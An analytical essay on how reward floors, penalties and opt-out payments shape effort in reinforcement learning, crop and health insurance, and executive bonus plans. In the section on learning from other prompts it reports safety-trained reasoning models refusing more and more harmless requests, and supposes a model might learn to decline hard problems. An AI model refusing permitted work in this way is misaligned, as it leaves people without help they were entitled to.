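Let G be the return from an episode, which is one attempt at the task from start to finish. A reward floor F replaces G with max(F, G), which adds F − G to every episode whose return is below F and nothing to the others. Potential-based additions change the return by the same amount, −Φ(start), for every episode that begins in the same state. If two routes from the same state return −8 and −5, a floor of −4 makes their returns equal, while a potential-based addition leaves the gap of 3 unchanged.

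A floor also makes the best action depend on past rewards. Suppose an agent's total reward is undiscounted and has a floor of 0, and its last choice is between a certain gain of 1 and an even bet on gaining or losing 4.

| Reward earned so far | Expected total, certain gain | Expected total, bet | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 5 | Certain gain |
| −3 | 0 | 0.5 | Bet |
| −10 | 0 | 0 | No difference |

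Without the floor, the certain gain is best in every row. With the floor, an agent slightly below it gambles, and one far below it has no reason to prefer either action. All three agents are in the same state, so a policy that depends only on the state cannot be best for all of them. An agent that cannot observe its past rewards must use one rule for all three cases, and the best rule depends on how often each case occurs.

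Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, solve this by adding one number, the *stock*, to the state. The designer chooses its starting value, and after each reward r it changes from c to (c + r)/γ. Because max(F, G) equals F + max(0, G − F), the designer can represent any floor F by starting the stock at −F and placing the floor at zero. The state and the stock then contain everything the agent needs from its history.

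Without the stock, *dynamic programming*, which works backwards from the end of a task one decision at a time, can handle very few goals of this kind. Ávila Pires and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Marthe and colleagues that, in tasks of fixed length without discounting, dynamic programming can maximise the average of a function of the return only if that function is a straight line or an exponential. Exponentials work because past earnings multiply the value of every option by the same factor, which leaves their order unchanged, whereas with a floor past earnings can change the order.

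A designer also generally cannot avoid the problem by choosing the reward for each state carefully. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) shows that no ordinary state-based reward can express the standard utility functions for risk-averse agents. Intuitively, for any ordinary reward, some policy that ignores the past is optimal, whereas an agent that cares about risk may need to take the past into account. Floors encourage risk, but the table shows that they create the same need for memory.

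In tasks with no time limit, a pass mark can also lead a planner that compares options one step at a time to produce a policy that waits forever. In an example from Ávila Pires and colleagues, an agent can wait and earn nothing, or act and earn 1, which ends the task. The agent aims only for a discounted return above zero. Waiting one more step never seems to matter, because the agent can still act later and any positive return counts as a success. A floor at zero does not cause this problem, because the agent's reward still shrinks with every delay.

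Sometimes a designer wants the risk-taking that a floor encourages. For example, a program that searches for new mathematical algorithms can discard its bad attempts, so only its best ones matter. Ávila Pires and colleagues prove that maximising the average of, say, the best 5% of returns reduces to maximising the average of max(0, G − k), where G is the return and k is a suitable threshold, and this is the reward of an agent with a floor at k.

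### Clipping each step

An engineer can also limit the reward for each step, for example by treating every loss greater than 1 as a loss of 1. This is still an ordinary reward function, so the agent does not need to track its total reward so far. However, the limit can distort choices even when the task is going well.

Suppose one route has a single step that loses 10, and another has three steps that lose 2 each. The second is better, with a total of −6. If each step's reward is clipped at −1, the totals become −1 and −3, and the agent takes the first route. A floor of −20 under the total would leave the second route best, and a floor of −5 would make the two equal. Clipping understates large individual losses regardless of what else happens in the episode. But an agent with clipped rewards still gains from avoiding small losses after it has lost a great deal, whereas an agent far below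 a floor on the total does not.

### A nearby exit

Quitting can be optimal without any floor if the task offers a cheap way out. Suppose a goal that pays +1 is n steps away, an exit that pays −1 is one step away, and each step costs c. Without discounting, the agent ends with 1 − nc if it goes to the goal and −1 − c if it takes the exit. The exit is better when

−1 − c > 1 − nc, or c > 2/(n − 1).

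With the goal five steps away, the agent quits if the penalty per step is more than 0.5. At a penalty of 0.6, for example, reaching the goal gives a total reward of −2, while taking the exit gives −1.6. With the goal 21 steps away, the agent quits if the penalty per step is more than 0.1.

The next table shows some of the earlier changes for n = 5. The potential is the number of steps the agent has advanced towards the goal.

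| Change to the reward | Total at the goal | Total at the exit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 5c | −1 − c | Exit if c > 0.5 |
| 1 per step forward, repaid at the end | 1 − 5c | −1 − c | Exit if c > 0.5 |
| 1 per step forward, kept | 6 − 5c | −1 − c | Exit if c > 1.75 |
| Floor of −1 under the total | The larger of −1 and 1 − 5c | −1 | No difference if c ≥ 0.4 |

Letting the agent keep credit makes it more persistent. The floor makes the agent less persistent when c is between 0.4 and 0.5, because it removes the agent's reason to prefer the goal.

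Adding a step penalty can change the best policy, because longer routes accumulate more of it. If the penalty represents something real, such as fuel use, an agent that takes the exit is making the right choice. But if an engineer adds the penalty only to make the agent hurry and sets it too high, the agent abandons goals that were worth reaching, which is giving up in the strict sense.

Gao (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1*, uses a standard textbook example, a grid with three rows and four columns. One exit gives a reward of +1 and another gives −1, and each move has a one in five chance of going in the wrong direction. If the penalty per step is more than about 1.63, the agent generally heads for the nearest exit, even if it is the −1 exit. With a penalty between 0.085 and 0.43, it takes the shortest route to the +1 exit, despite some risk of ending up in the −1 exit. At 0.04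 it takes a detour to lower that risk, and below 0.022 it avoids any move that could end in the −1 exit, even if it has to bump into walls for a while. If steps are rewarded instead of penalised, the agent never leaves the grid.

### Planning when failure has a price

Some tasks contain *dead ends*, states from which the goal cannot be reached. If every policy might hit a dead end, a planner that minimises the average cost of reaching the goal cannot compare policies, because every average is infinite. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, make the averages finite by setting a penalty D for failure.

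If the penalty D applies only at dead ends, a state with some chance of reaching the goal can have a higher expected cost than a dead end, however large D is. Suppose a state's only action costs ε(D + 1) and reaches the goal with a small probability ε, but otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost from this state is ε(D + 1) + (1 − ε)D = D + ε, compared with D at a dead end.

Kolobov and colleagues therefore let the agent stop and pay D wherever the expected cost of going on is at least D. The lowest expected cost J from each state then satisfies

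J(s) = min{D, min over a of [C(s, a) + E J(s′)]},

where C(s, a) is the cost of the action. They show that this is equivalent to giving the agent an extra action in every state, which costs D and ends the task. The exit in the earlier example is such an action at the starting point. Compared with the +1 at the goal, it costs 2 + c, and the agent uses it when the goal would cost more.

In pay-schedule terms, this is an opt-out payment of −D. Stopping does not recover the money the agent has already paid for earlier steps, so past costs do not affect its choice and it needs no stock. A floor under the total would also refund past losses.

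The size of D determines how hard the agent tries. In one of the paper's examples, a risky action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time but otherwise leads to a dead end, while a safe action costs 3 and always succeeds. The risky action has an expected cost of 1 + D/2. The agent therefore quits at once if D is below 2, takes the risky action if D is between 2 and 4, and takes the safe action if D is above 4. At exactly 4, the two actions have the same expected cost, although the safe action succeeds twice as often.

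Kolobov and colleagues prove that every task of this kind has such a threshold. When the penalty D is above this threshold, the agent first maximises its chance of success and only then minimises cost. They know of no general method for finding the threshold in advance, but a penalty of 500 was high enough in all 21 of their test problems.

Paying D can be sensible. Kolobov and colleagues describe someone who remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. Missing it loses only the price of the ticket, so hiring a private jet makes no sense. Suppose the ticket cost $300 and a regular flight costs $200 but has a 30% chance of arriving too late. Flying has an expected cost of $290, slightly less than the $300 lost by staying home. If the chance of arriving late is 40%, the expected cost rises to $320, so staying home is better. Paying D amounts to giving up only if D is smaller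 than the real loss from failure, for instance because someone else bears part of that loss.

### When the learner receives no signal

All these results describe the best policy for an agent that knows the task. A learner has to find that policy from the rewards for its own attempts. In group-relative training, a language model writes G answers to the same prompt, and answer i receives the reward rᵢ. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the usual formula for its *advantage*:

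Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(σ + ε).

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The update for the prompt is the sum, over all answers in the group, of each answer's advantage times the direction that would make that answer more likely.

When the signal is missing, each rᵢ equals r̄, so every advantage and the update are 0. The table shows the advantages for groups of eight answers, ignoring ε.

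| Rewards in the group | Correct answer | "I don't know" | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 wrong at 0 | – | – | 0 |
| 8 wrong at 0.3 | – | – | 0 |
| 1 correct at 1, 7 wrong at 0 | 2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| 1 correct at 1, 7 wrong at 0.3 | 2.65 | – | −0.38 |
| 1 "I don't know" at 0.3, 7 wrong at 0 | – | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 correct at 1, 1 "I don't know" at 0.3, 6 wrong at 0 | 2.53 | 0.41 | −0.49 |

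Raising the reward for every wrong answer from 0 to 0.3 has no effect, because the formula subtracts the average reward and divides by the spread of rewards. But if "I don't know" earns 0.3 and no answer is correct, abstaining is reinforced as strongly as a correct answer earning 1 would have been. Even a small reward for abstaining can therefore strongly affect training on prompts that the model cannot yet solve.

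Potential-based credit also disappears from this formula. If the whole answer counts as one action, the added reward reduces to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every answer in the group. Any partial credit that affects this kind of training must therefore take another form, and the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that such credit is harmless.

When a model keeps failing on such prompts, the rewards have provided no information about the reward for success or the effort required, so its failures do not result from weighing the two and giving up. If each answer has a 1% chance of being correct, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct answer. Drawing 64 answers per prompt reduces the share to 53%.

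Worked solutions can also help. Cai and colleagues trained five models on mathematics problems and measured the share of test problems that each could solve at least once in 256 attempts. Ordinary group-relative training lowered the share by 0.5 percentage points on average. In a second version, the researchers repeatedly showed the models 20 problems at the edge of their ability, with worked solutions, before continuing the training, and the share rose by 9.8 points.

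### Learning from other prompts

A model's behaviour on a prompt can change even when the rewards for that prompt produce no update. All prompts use the same network, so an update from one can change the answers to another. The training objective usually also includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, which can still pull the model back towards the reference when the rewards are tied.

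Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, observed such a spread while training reasoning models to be safe. Rewards rose quickly over the first 40 training steps and then stayed close to their maximum, but the models refused more and more harmless requests until about step 100. Liu and colleagues think the models had learned to react to words such as "exploit", which often appear in harmful requests but also in harmless ones. After step 100, nearly every answer earned the full reward, and the updates shrank sharply.

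A model could stop trying on hard problems in the same way. If training rewards it for declining some prompts, it may start to decline similar ones, including prompts on which its attempts have always earned the same reward. Researchers would therefore also have to look at the rewards for related problems to find out why a model declines a particular one.

### When a wrong reward for a partial result helps

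Partial credit can break ties between wrong answers, but the resulting updates may lead the model away from the best answer. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied which answers become more likely when the reward differs from an answer's true quality. In their simplest model, each answer to a single prompt has a score, and answers with higher scores are more likely. If the answers have nothing in common, policy gradient training changes the score of answer y at the rate

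π(y)·(r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) is its reward and V is the current average reward. A common answer that is slightly better than average can therefore gain much faster than a rare one that is excellent.

Suppose the best answer earns 1 and has a probability of 1%, a mediocre answer earns 0.8 and has a probability of 20%, and 79 poor answers earn −1 and have a probability of 1% each. The average reward is −0.62. The best answer's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, and the mediocre answer's at 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284. The best answer's probability falls at first because the mediocre answer's score rises so much faster. If the mediocre answer earned −1 instead, only the best answer would be above average, and its probability would rise from the start.

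Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long. If the best answer has starting probability p, learning takes at least on the order of p^(−14/13) steps when the mediocre answer receives its true reward, and at most on the order of 1/p steps when it receives the minimum. The difference grows without limit as p shrinks, although the ratio between the bounds grows slowly. A mediocre answer that resembles the best one need not hinder learning, but one with opposing features may prevent the model from ever finding the best answer.

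These results lead to a classification of errors, which applies to partial answers as follows:

| Reward for the partial answer | Condition | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong by any amount | The model almost never gives this answer | Almost none |
| Wrong, but below the model's initial average | The answer is not one of the best | Usually none |
| Too low | The answer is mediocre, and more common than the best one | Can speed learning up |
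| Too high, but below the reward for the best answer | The answer is poor, and more common than the best one | Can stall learning |
| Above the reward for the best answer | The answer is poor | The model can learn the poor answer instead |

The result for rare answers covers a fixed amount of training, and the answer must be rarer for the result to hold over longer training. The proofs also assume a very simple model, a single prompt, and exact updates rather than estimates from samples.

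Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 automatic graders and tried to predict which grader would produce the most improvement. The classification helped only a little. Ignoring ranking errors that are harmless under the theory usually gave better predictions than counting every error, but the correlation with actual improvement stayed below 0.4.

The researchers also tested partial credit. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to follow two formatting rules in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One version of the training gave a reward of 0.5 for each rule followed, and the other gave 1 for following both and nothing otherwise. When one rule was much easier for the model at the outset, the model could end up learning only that rule with partial credit, but could learn both with the all-or-nothing reward. When the rules were about equally easy, both rewards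 tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases with one much easier rule in which the model learned both rules quickly with partial credit but failed to learn them with the all-or-nothing reward.

A model that has learned only the easier rule earns 0.5 for almost every answer, so it again lacks a signal to learn from. If one answer in a thousand follows both rules, more than 99% of groups of eight contain none. An all-or-nothing reward would produce just as many tied groups at that point. It helps earlier in training, when answers that follow both rules are still fairly common and partial credit would draw the model away from them.

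## Insurance: what farm and health records show

A farmer with crop insurance faces something close to the max(10, y) schedule. Farmers usually know how to help a struggling crop, and often learn by midsummer that the harvest will be poor. If insured farmers then stop spending on the crop, it is probably because saving it no longer pays, not because they don't know how.

### How a crop guarantee works

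American crop insurance starts from a farm's *actual production history*, its average yield over the past four to ten years. The farmer chooses to insure between 50% and 85% of that average. Under Revenue Protection, one of the most common policies, the guarantee is the insured yield multiplied by a price. That price is either the one projected at the start of the season or the actual price at harvest, whichever is higher (Yu and Hendricks 2020, *Input Use Decisions with Greater Information on Crop Conditions*). If the crop is worth less than the guarantee, the insurer pays the difference.

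Suppose a corn farm has a history of 150 bushels an acre and insures 80% of it, or 120 bushels. At a projected price of $4, the guarantee is $480 an acre. By July one field is heading for 100 bushels, and a fungicide that costs $25 an acre would save 15 more. If the harvest price is also $4, the farmer's choice looks like this:

| | Value of crop | Insurance payment | Cost of fungicide | Farmer keeps |
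|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fungicide | $400 | $80 | $0 | $480 |
| Fungicide | $460 | $20 | $25 | $455 |

Spraying costs $25 and adds $60 of crop, so an uninsured farmer would gain $35. The insured farmer loses $25, because every dollar of extra crop reduces the insurance payment by a dollar. An insured farmer who leaves the field unsprayed is therefore giving up in the strict sense.

The flat region also depends on the price at harvest. If corn rises to $5, the guarantee rises to $600, and the farmer still gains nothing from improving a harvest below 120 bushels. If corn falls to $3, the guarantee stays at $480, and the flat region extends to 160 bushels, which is more than the farm's normal harvest.

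Another policy, Yield Protection, pays the projected price, here $4, for each bushel below the guaranteed yield. When the harvest is below that yield, saving a bushel earns the farmer the market price but reduces the insurance payment by $4. The farmer gains $1 per bushel saved when corn sells for $5 and loses $1 when it sells for $3.

### What a bad forecast does

Most research on insured farmers' use of inputs concerns decisions made before planting, when nobody knows how the season will go. Yu and Hendricks instead model a farmer who decides on an input such as pesticide or late fertiliser after receiving a forecast. In the model, the yield is either good or bad, the price is either high or low, and Revenue Protection pays out in every case except a good yield with a high price.

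Let b be the chance of a bad yield, l the chance of a low price when the yield is good, f′ the extra bushels from one more unit of input, and c the cost of that unit. For a risk-neutral farmer, the expected gain from the unit is

- without insurance: (average price)·f′ − c
- with Revenue Protection: (1 − b)·(1 − l)·(high price)·f′ − c.

An insured farmer benefits from an extra bushel only when the insurance does not pay out. A forecast changes b, the chance of a bad yield. If b₀ is the long-run chance of a bad yield and θ is the accuracy of the forecast, between 0 and 1, then b becomes θ + (1 − θ)·b₀ after a bad forecast and (1 − θ)·b₀ after a good one.

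The next table applies these formulas to a farm that has a bad yield one year in five. The price of a bushel is $3 in a quarter of the good years and $5 in all other years. Each entry is the average value of an extra bushel to the farmer.

| Forecast | Chance of a bad yield | Uninsured | Yield Protection | Revenue Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | $4.60 | $3.80 | $3.00 |
| Bad, θ = 0.5 | 60% | $4.80 | $2.40 | $1.50 |
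| Bad, θ = 1 | 100% | $5.00 | $1.00 | $0 |
| Good, θ = 0.5 | 10% | $4.55 | $4.15 | $3.38 |
| Good, θ = 1 | 0% | $4.50 | $4.50 | $3.75 |

After a bad forecast, an insured farmer has much less reason to spend on the crop, while an uninsured farmer has slightly more, because poor harvests tend to raise prices. A risk-averse uninsured farmer spends more only if the expected price rises enough, but the gap between insured and uninsured farmers still grows.

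The zero in the table depends on Yu and Hendricks's assumption that a farmer would never find it worthwhile to use enough of the input to lift a bad crop above the guarantee. But in the corn example, a field heading for 115 bushels would reach 130 with the fungicide. The farmer would keep $40 for the 10 bushels above the guarantee, and so would spray. Yu and Hendricks therefore assume part of their conclusion, and their model cannot show how many poor crops are too far below the guarantee for farmers to gain from saving them.

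The model also assumes the input adds the same number of bushels in good and bad weather. But fertiliser may do little in a drought, so even an uninsured farmer might use less of it.

Yu and Hendricks motivate their model with an example from southwest Ohio. After poor weather there in 2016, a local farmer guessed that corn in the area had received less than 20% of the normal fungicide. The farmer explained that people who expected an insurance claim saw the spray as "a non-recoverable cost". This reasoning matches the model, but the figure is one person's estimate, with no spraying records and no comparison with uninsured neighbours.

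In the example, an extra bushel is worth an average of $3.00 over many years to a farmer with Revenue Protection, however accurate the forecast. But a better forecast changes when the farmer spends. If yield rises with the square root of input, for instance, the insured farmer uses 43% as much input as the uninsured farmer when there is no forecast, and 53% as much on average when the forecast is perfect. Yet insurance payouts rise, because the farmer now spends nothing in years when the insurer covers the whole shortfall.

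Yu and Hendricks prove that, under standard assumptions about risk aversion, average moral hazard falls in this way for risk-averse farmers if low prices are sufficiently more common in good years than in bad ones. They could not prove that payouts always rise, but in their simulations payouts fell only when bad yields occurred more than half the time.

### Kansas wheat in good and bad years

If farmers respond to the guarantee mainly when a crop is failing, records should show more moral hazard in poor years. Coble, Knight and colleagues (1997) tested this in *An Expected-Indemnity Approach to the Measurement of Moral Hazard in Crop Insurance*, using production and insurance data from 1986 to 1990 for a panel of Kansas wheat farms.

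Some researchers have measured moral hazard through the expected indemnity, or average insurance payout, instead of through inputs. Weaver and Kim (2002) restate the logic in *Designing Crop Insurance to Manage Moral Hazard Costs*. A higher guarantee increases payouts even if farmers change nothing, because more harvests fall short of it. Moral hazard is the further increase caused by farmers changing what they do.

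In the corn field example, 60% coverage guarantees 90 bushels, so the farmer sprays, harvests 115 and receives no payout. With 80% coverage, the farmer would receive $20 after spraying but $80 without it, and so doesn't spray. Of the $80 increase in the payout, $20 comes from the higher guarantee and $60 from moral hazard.

Coble and colleagues found that moral hazard affected payouts in poor years, but detected no significant moral hazard in good years. Their measure covers every hidden decision that affects the harvest, including the timing and care of the work, which don't show up in spending records. Yu and Hendricks interpret the result as a sign that farmers act on how they expect the crop to turn out.

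The contrast between years is weaker evidence than it seems. In a good year, few farms come close to their guarantee, so even a large cut in effort would hardly change payouts, and the test could miss it. In poor years, some of the extra payout might reflect understated harvests rather than neglected crops. Farmers also choose their own coverage, so those with riskier land may buy more. Gunnsteinsson (2016) avoided this problem in *Information Asymmetries in Crop Insurance* by assigning insurance at random in the Philippines.

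### Payments for not planting

American crop insurance also includes an opt-out payment, called *prevented planting*. It pays a share of the guarantee if drought, flooding or another insured hazard keeps a farmer from planting by a set date. *Moral Hazard and Subsidized Crop Insurance* (Wu, Goodwin and Coble, 2019) puts the usual share at 50% to 60%, depending on the crop. Farmers can buy a slightly higher share for an extra premium.

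Boyer and Smith, in *Evaluating Changes to Prevented Planting Provision on Moral Hazard*, describe the alternatives. The farmer can plant the insured crop during the next 20 to 25 days, but the guarantee falls by 1% for each day of delay. The farmer can instead plant a different crop after that period and receive 35% of the payment. To collect the full payment, the farmer must leave the land bare or sow a cover crop, which protects the soil.

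Suppose the corn farm could plant ten days late and spend another $200 an acre growing and harvesting the crop. An uninsured farmer would plant if the crop were likely to be worth more than $200, or 50 bushels at $4. The insured farmer can take 55% of $480, or $264, for not planting, so planting is better only if the crop is likely to be worth more than $464, or 116 bushels. At 110 bushels, planting would produce $240 more than it cost, but the farmer is $24 better off taking the payment.

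The payment is meant to cover what farmers have already spent on the crop, but it often exceeds that amount. Wu and colleagues cite estimates that payments averaged more than 1.5 times the pre-planting costs of corn and cotton. According to Boyer and Smith, government auditors found that payments from 2008 to 2011 exceeded farmers' estimated losses by more than $480 million. In 2017 the government cut the share for corn from 60% to 55%.

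Wu and colleagues tested whether crop prices and fertiliser costs affected insurance claims after accounting for the weather. They used county insurance records and chose the best predictors of claims from 305 measures of temperature, rainfall and drought. If farmers claimed only when they could not plant, neither prices nor costs should have had much effect. Claims for corn, soybeans, sorghum and cotton rose when the expected crop price fell or fertiliser became more expensive, but wheat claims did not show this pattern.

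For corn, the estimated effect of the expected price was nearly twice as large in the Prairie Pothole Region, an area of the northern plains that accounts for over half of the crop's prevented planting payments. In 2012 the government raised concerns about claims for wetlands there, because the weather had been extremely dry and should not have delayed planting.

These results show that farmers treat some claims as an economic choice, but they don't show how much worthwhile planting the payment prevents. Low prices and expensive fertiliser would also discourage uninsured farmers from planting wet fields. County records cannot show which farmers would have planted profitably without the payment and which would have left the field idle anyway.

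Boyer and Smith used field trials in Tennessee, which recorded how yields changed with the planting date, to compare the profit from planting late with the opt-out payment at several levels of coverage. Corn growers had a stronger incentive than soybean growers to take the payment, though a lower payment would probably weaken that incentive. Soybean growers were unlikely to abandon a profitable crop at any coverage level studied.

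Farmers have also responded to the rules on second crops. Before a 2000 law penalised second crops, farmers planted one on about 36% of the land for which they had claimed prevented planting. A later audit found almost no second crops. Wu and colleagues report the figure as 0.01% of the land, while Boyer and Smith report it as 0.1% of the farmers. Much of the land was probably still usable later in the season, but planting it would have reduced the payment. The law also made a second crop more costly in later years, because the insurer would record a yield of only 60% of the farm's average for the first crop.

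Some prevented planting claims may be fraudulent. In *Determinants of Anomalous Prevented Planting Claims*, Rejesus, Lovell and colleagues studied claims in which farmers in the southern United States blamed a hazard that was not widespread in their area. Farmers were more likely to file such a claim if they had bought extra prevented planting coverage, if their expected crop was worth less, or if they had claimed before. A farmer who files a false claim has given up only if they would otherwise have grown a worthwhile crop.

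### Why insured farmers may use more inputs

Studies have reached different conclusions about whether insured farms use more fertiliser and pesticide. *Effects of crop insurance on farm input use* (Regmi, Briggeman and Featherstone, 2022) summarises a 1993 study by Horowitz and Lichtenberg, which found that insured farms applied 19% more nitrogen per acre than uninsured ones and spent 21% more on pesticides. But in 1996 Smith and Goodwin, who allowed for the possibility that farmers choose their insurance and inputs together, found that insured Kansas wheat farms spent $4.23 less per acre on fertiliser.

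Insurance can raise the use of an input that adds more to the harvest in good years than in bad ones. Such an input makes income less predictable, which discourages a risk-averse farmer from using it. A guarantee limits the damage from bad years, so the farmer is more willing to use it. Horowitz and Lichtenberg thought that both nitrogen and pesticides work this way, although other economists expect pesticides to reduce risk. Insurance may also lead farmers to switch to crops that need more fertiliser.

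Farmers who buy more insurance differ from others in many ways, so simply comparing the two groups can mislead. *Does Federal Crop Insurance Make Environmental Externalities from Agriculture Worse?* (Weber, Key and O'Donoghue, 2016) followed American farms that appeared more than once in a government survey between 2000 and 2013. Growing subsidies and rising prices gave farmers reasons to buy more coverage, but those already close to the legal maximum could add little. Weber and colleagues used this difference to estimate the effect of coverage.

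One study found that 10% more coverage, measured by the premium per acre, raised spending on fertiliser and chemicals by about 0.1%. An ordinary comparison of changes in coverage and spending gave 0.4%. Even at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, doubling coverage would raise spending on fertiliser or chemicals by only about 2%.

Regmi and colleagues studied records from Kansas farms between 1993 and 2016. Insured farms used more chemicals and seed per acre than uninsured farms, but changes in the level of coverage had no significant effect on chemical use.

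### What a poor harvest costs later

The production history gives insured farmers another reason to look after a crop, because a lower history reduces both the size of later payouts and the chance of receiving one (Walters 2018, *Ag Economists Study How Crop Insurance May Affect Input Decisions*). Mieno, Walters and Fulginiti (2018), in *Input Use under Crop Insurance*, simulated this effect on nitrogen use. A farmer who considered only the current year applied much less nitrogen with insurance than without. One who also considered future coverage applied almost as much as without insurance, and more than that at low coverage levels.

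The effect can be smaller once the farmer knows that this year's crop will fail. In the corn example, not spraying lowers the harvest by 15 bushels, which lowers the ten-year average by 1.5 bushels and the guarantee by $4.80 an acre. If the farm receives a payout two years in five, the lower guarantee reduces payouts by about $19 an acre over the next decade, before discounting and any rise in premiums. This is less than the $25 the farmer saves by not spraying, so the farmer doesn't spray, though a fungicide costing $15 would be worth using.

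Some farms' yield histories are also partly protected from bad harvests. One rule lets farmers replace very low yields with a higher figure, so making a terrible harvest worse may not lower their average. According to Adhikari, Knight and Belasco (2013), 62% of insured cotton units in Texas used this substitution in 2008, as did 46% of insured wheat units in Kansas and 15% of insured corn units in Illinois. A full prevented planting claim does not lower the yield history at all, so farmers who take the opt-out payment don't need to keep growing to protect theirs.

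### Why annual totals can miss the response

The studies that find little effect on inputs are consistent with the Kansas wheat results because they measure different things. Weber and colleagues used annual spending, which mostly reflects ordinary seasons and includes purchases made before a farmer could know a crop would fail.

Suppose a farmer learns in one year out of five that the crop is failing, with a fifth of the year's input spending still to come, and cancels half of what remains. Total spending falls by 10% in that year but by only 2% on average. If insurance also leads the farmer to spend 2% more otherwise, the average hardly changes. A study using annual spending totals would find no effect, even though the farmer cuts back on every failing crop.

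Insured farmers may stop caring for failing crops, but a small annual effect is not evidence that they do. The annual totals would look much the same if farmers kept caring for those crops. To test this, researchers would need records of mid-season spending from insured and uninsured farms whose crops were in equally poor condition. Coble and colleagues came closer by separating poor years from good ones, but they measured payouts, not farmers' work.

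### Deductibles and spending caps in health insurance

Many American health plans have a *deductible*, an amount that patients must pay each year before the insurer contributes. Patients then usually pay a share of each bill until they reach an annual cap, after which covered care is free. A graph of the patient's costs against total spending on care has kinks where the patient reaches the deductible and the cap, and is flat after the cap.

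In *What Does a Deductible Do?* (2017), Brot-Goldberg, Chandra and colleagues studied a large firm that moved its employees from free care to a plan with a high deductible. Spending fell by about 12 to 14%. Employees used less care, including preventive care that may have been valuable, rather than finding cheaper providers. While still below the deductible, they spent 42% less than predicted from the price they could expect to face at the end of the year. An employee who is certain to pass the deductible saves little by postponing a visit, because an early bill counts toward the deductible. Many seem to have responded to the current price anyway, much as some pensioners misread the kink in Social Security.

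Patients seem to give some weight to the prices they will face later in the year. Aron-Dine, Einav and colleagues (2015), in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, compared people who joined the same plans at different times of year. Late joiners initially paid the same price for care but had less time to pass the deductible before it reset in January, and they used less care in their first months.

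Spending on care is a poor measure of effort to prevent a bad outcome. It can pay for treatment that saves a life or for a scan that changes nothing, and it leaves out what patients do for themselves, such as exercising or taking their pills on time. Crop insurance pays more when the harvest is worse, so it reduces the farmer's gain from saving the crop. But health insurance pays for treatment, so a patient above the cap pays less for care and still gets the full benefit of better health. Higher spending above the cap may be wasteful, but it doesn't mean patients have stopped trying to recover.

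## Pay plans and school targets: what the records show

Executive bonuses usually start only once the company's annual profit passes a minimum. In a bad year, a slightly better result earns the executive no extra money, much as a slightly better harvest earns none for a farmer whose crop is far below the guarantee. Company accounts, sales figures and exam results should therefore show signs of people giving up, but people can also change a recorded result without changing the work behind it.

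### Bonuses that start at a minimum profit

*The Effect of Bonus Schemes on Accounting Decisions* (Healy, 1984; published in a journal in 1985) examined the bonus plans of 94 large American companies over 1,527 company-years. A typical plan set aside a fixed percentage of any profit above a lower bound. In 1980, for instance, Standard Oil of California allowed 2% of the income that exceeded 6% of its capital. In 447 of the company-years, the plan also had an upper limit.

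Healy looked at *accruals*, the difference between reported profit and cash flow from operations. Accounting rules determine some accruals, such as the depreciation of machinery. Managers can choose others, for example by delaying a delivery until the next year or writing off losses early. Such choices mostly move profit between years, so a company that reports less now can report more later.

Suppose a plan pays a manager a bonus of 2% of profit above $100 million, and the manager can shift as much as $10 million of profit between this year and next. The manager expects next year's profit to be $110 million. The table shows the total bonus over the two years, in millions of dollars.

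| This year's profit before any move | No move | $10 million moved into this year | $10 million moved into next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 95 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 115 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

At a profit of 80 or 95, the manager does best by making the bad year look worse, which accountants call *taking a bath*. At 115, all three choices pay the same, so a manager who prefers money sooner moves profit into this year. Linear pay, which deters gambling in Barron and colleagues' model, would also remove the gain from shifting profit between years, because total profit over the two years stays the same.

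Healy's results partly fit this prediction. Among plans without an upper limit, accruals averaged −3.7% of assets in the 74 company-years with profits below the minimum, compared with −1.6% in the 1,006 company-years above it. However, negative accruals were about equally common in both groups, at 62% and 64% of company-years. In plans with both limits, negative accruals were more common below the minimum and above the maximum than in between.

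Healy warned that his method could produce a difference in accruals below the minimum even if nobody manipulated anything. Suppose every company has a cash flow of 105, and accounting rules add or subtract 10 with equal probability. If the minimum is 100, the companies with 10 subtracted report 95 and go into the low group, while the others report 115. Accruals in the low group are 20 lower only because Healy sorted the companies by reported profit.

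Holthausen, Larcker and Sloan (1995), in *Annual bonus schemes and the manipulation of earnings*, repeated Healy's tests with other data. They found that managers lowered reported profit once their bonus had reached its maximum, but found no sign that they did so below the minimum. They concluded that Healy's method had probably produced his result below the minimum. Gaver, Gaver and Austin (1995), in *Additional evidence on bonus plans and income management*, found instead that managers below the minimum tended to raise reported profit, as they would if they wanted profits to look steady from year to year.

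### Late changes in the tax bill

In *Reexamining and Refining Bonus-Induced Earnings Management*, Ma and Olson (2026) used company taxes to separate manipulation from ordinary business conditions. After three quarters, an American company must give its best estimate of its tax rate for the whole year. Ma and Olson applied that rate to the year's actual pre-tax profit to estimate what the company would have reported without a late change in the rate. The higher the final rate, the lower the reported after-tax profit.

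The sample covers 948 company-years from 2010 to 2017. Among companies that ended below the bonus minimum, those with larger shortfalls raised their tax rates more. A shortfall one standard deviation larger was associated with a return on assets about 0.15 percentage points lower. Companies above the maximum showed no sign of shifting profits to later years. These results support Healy's prediction below the minimum but not above the maximum, the opposite of what Holthausen and colleagues found.

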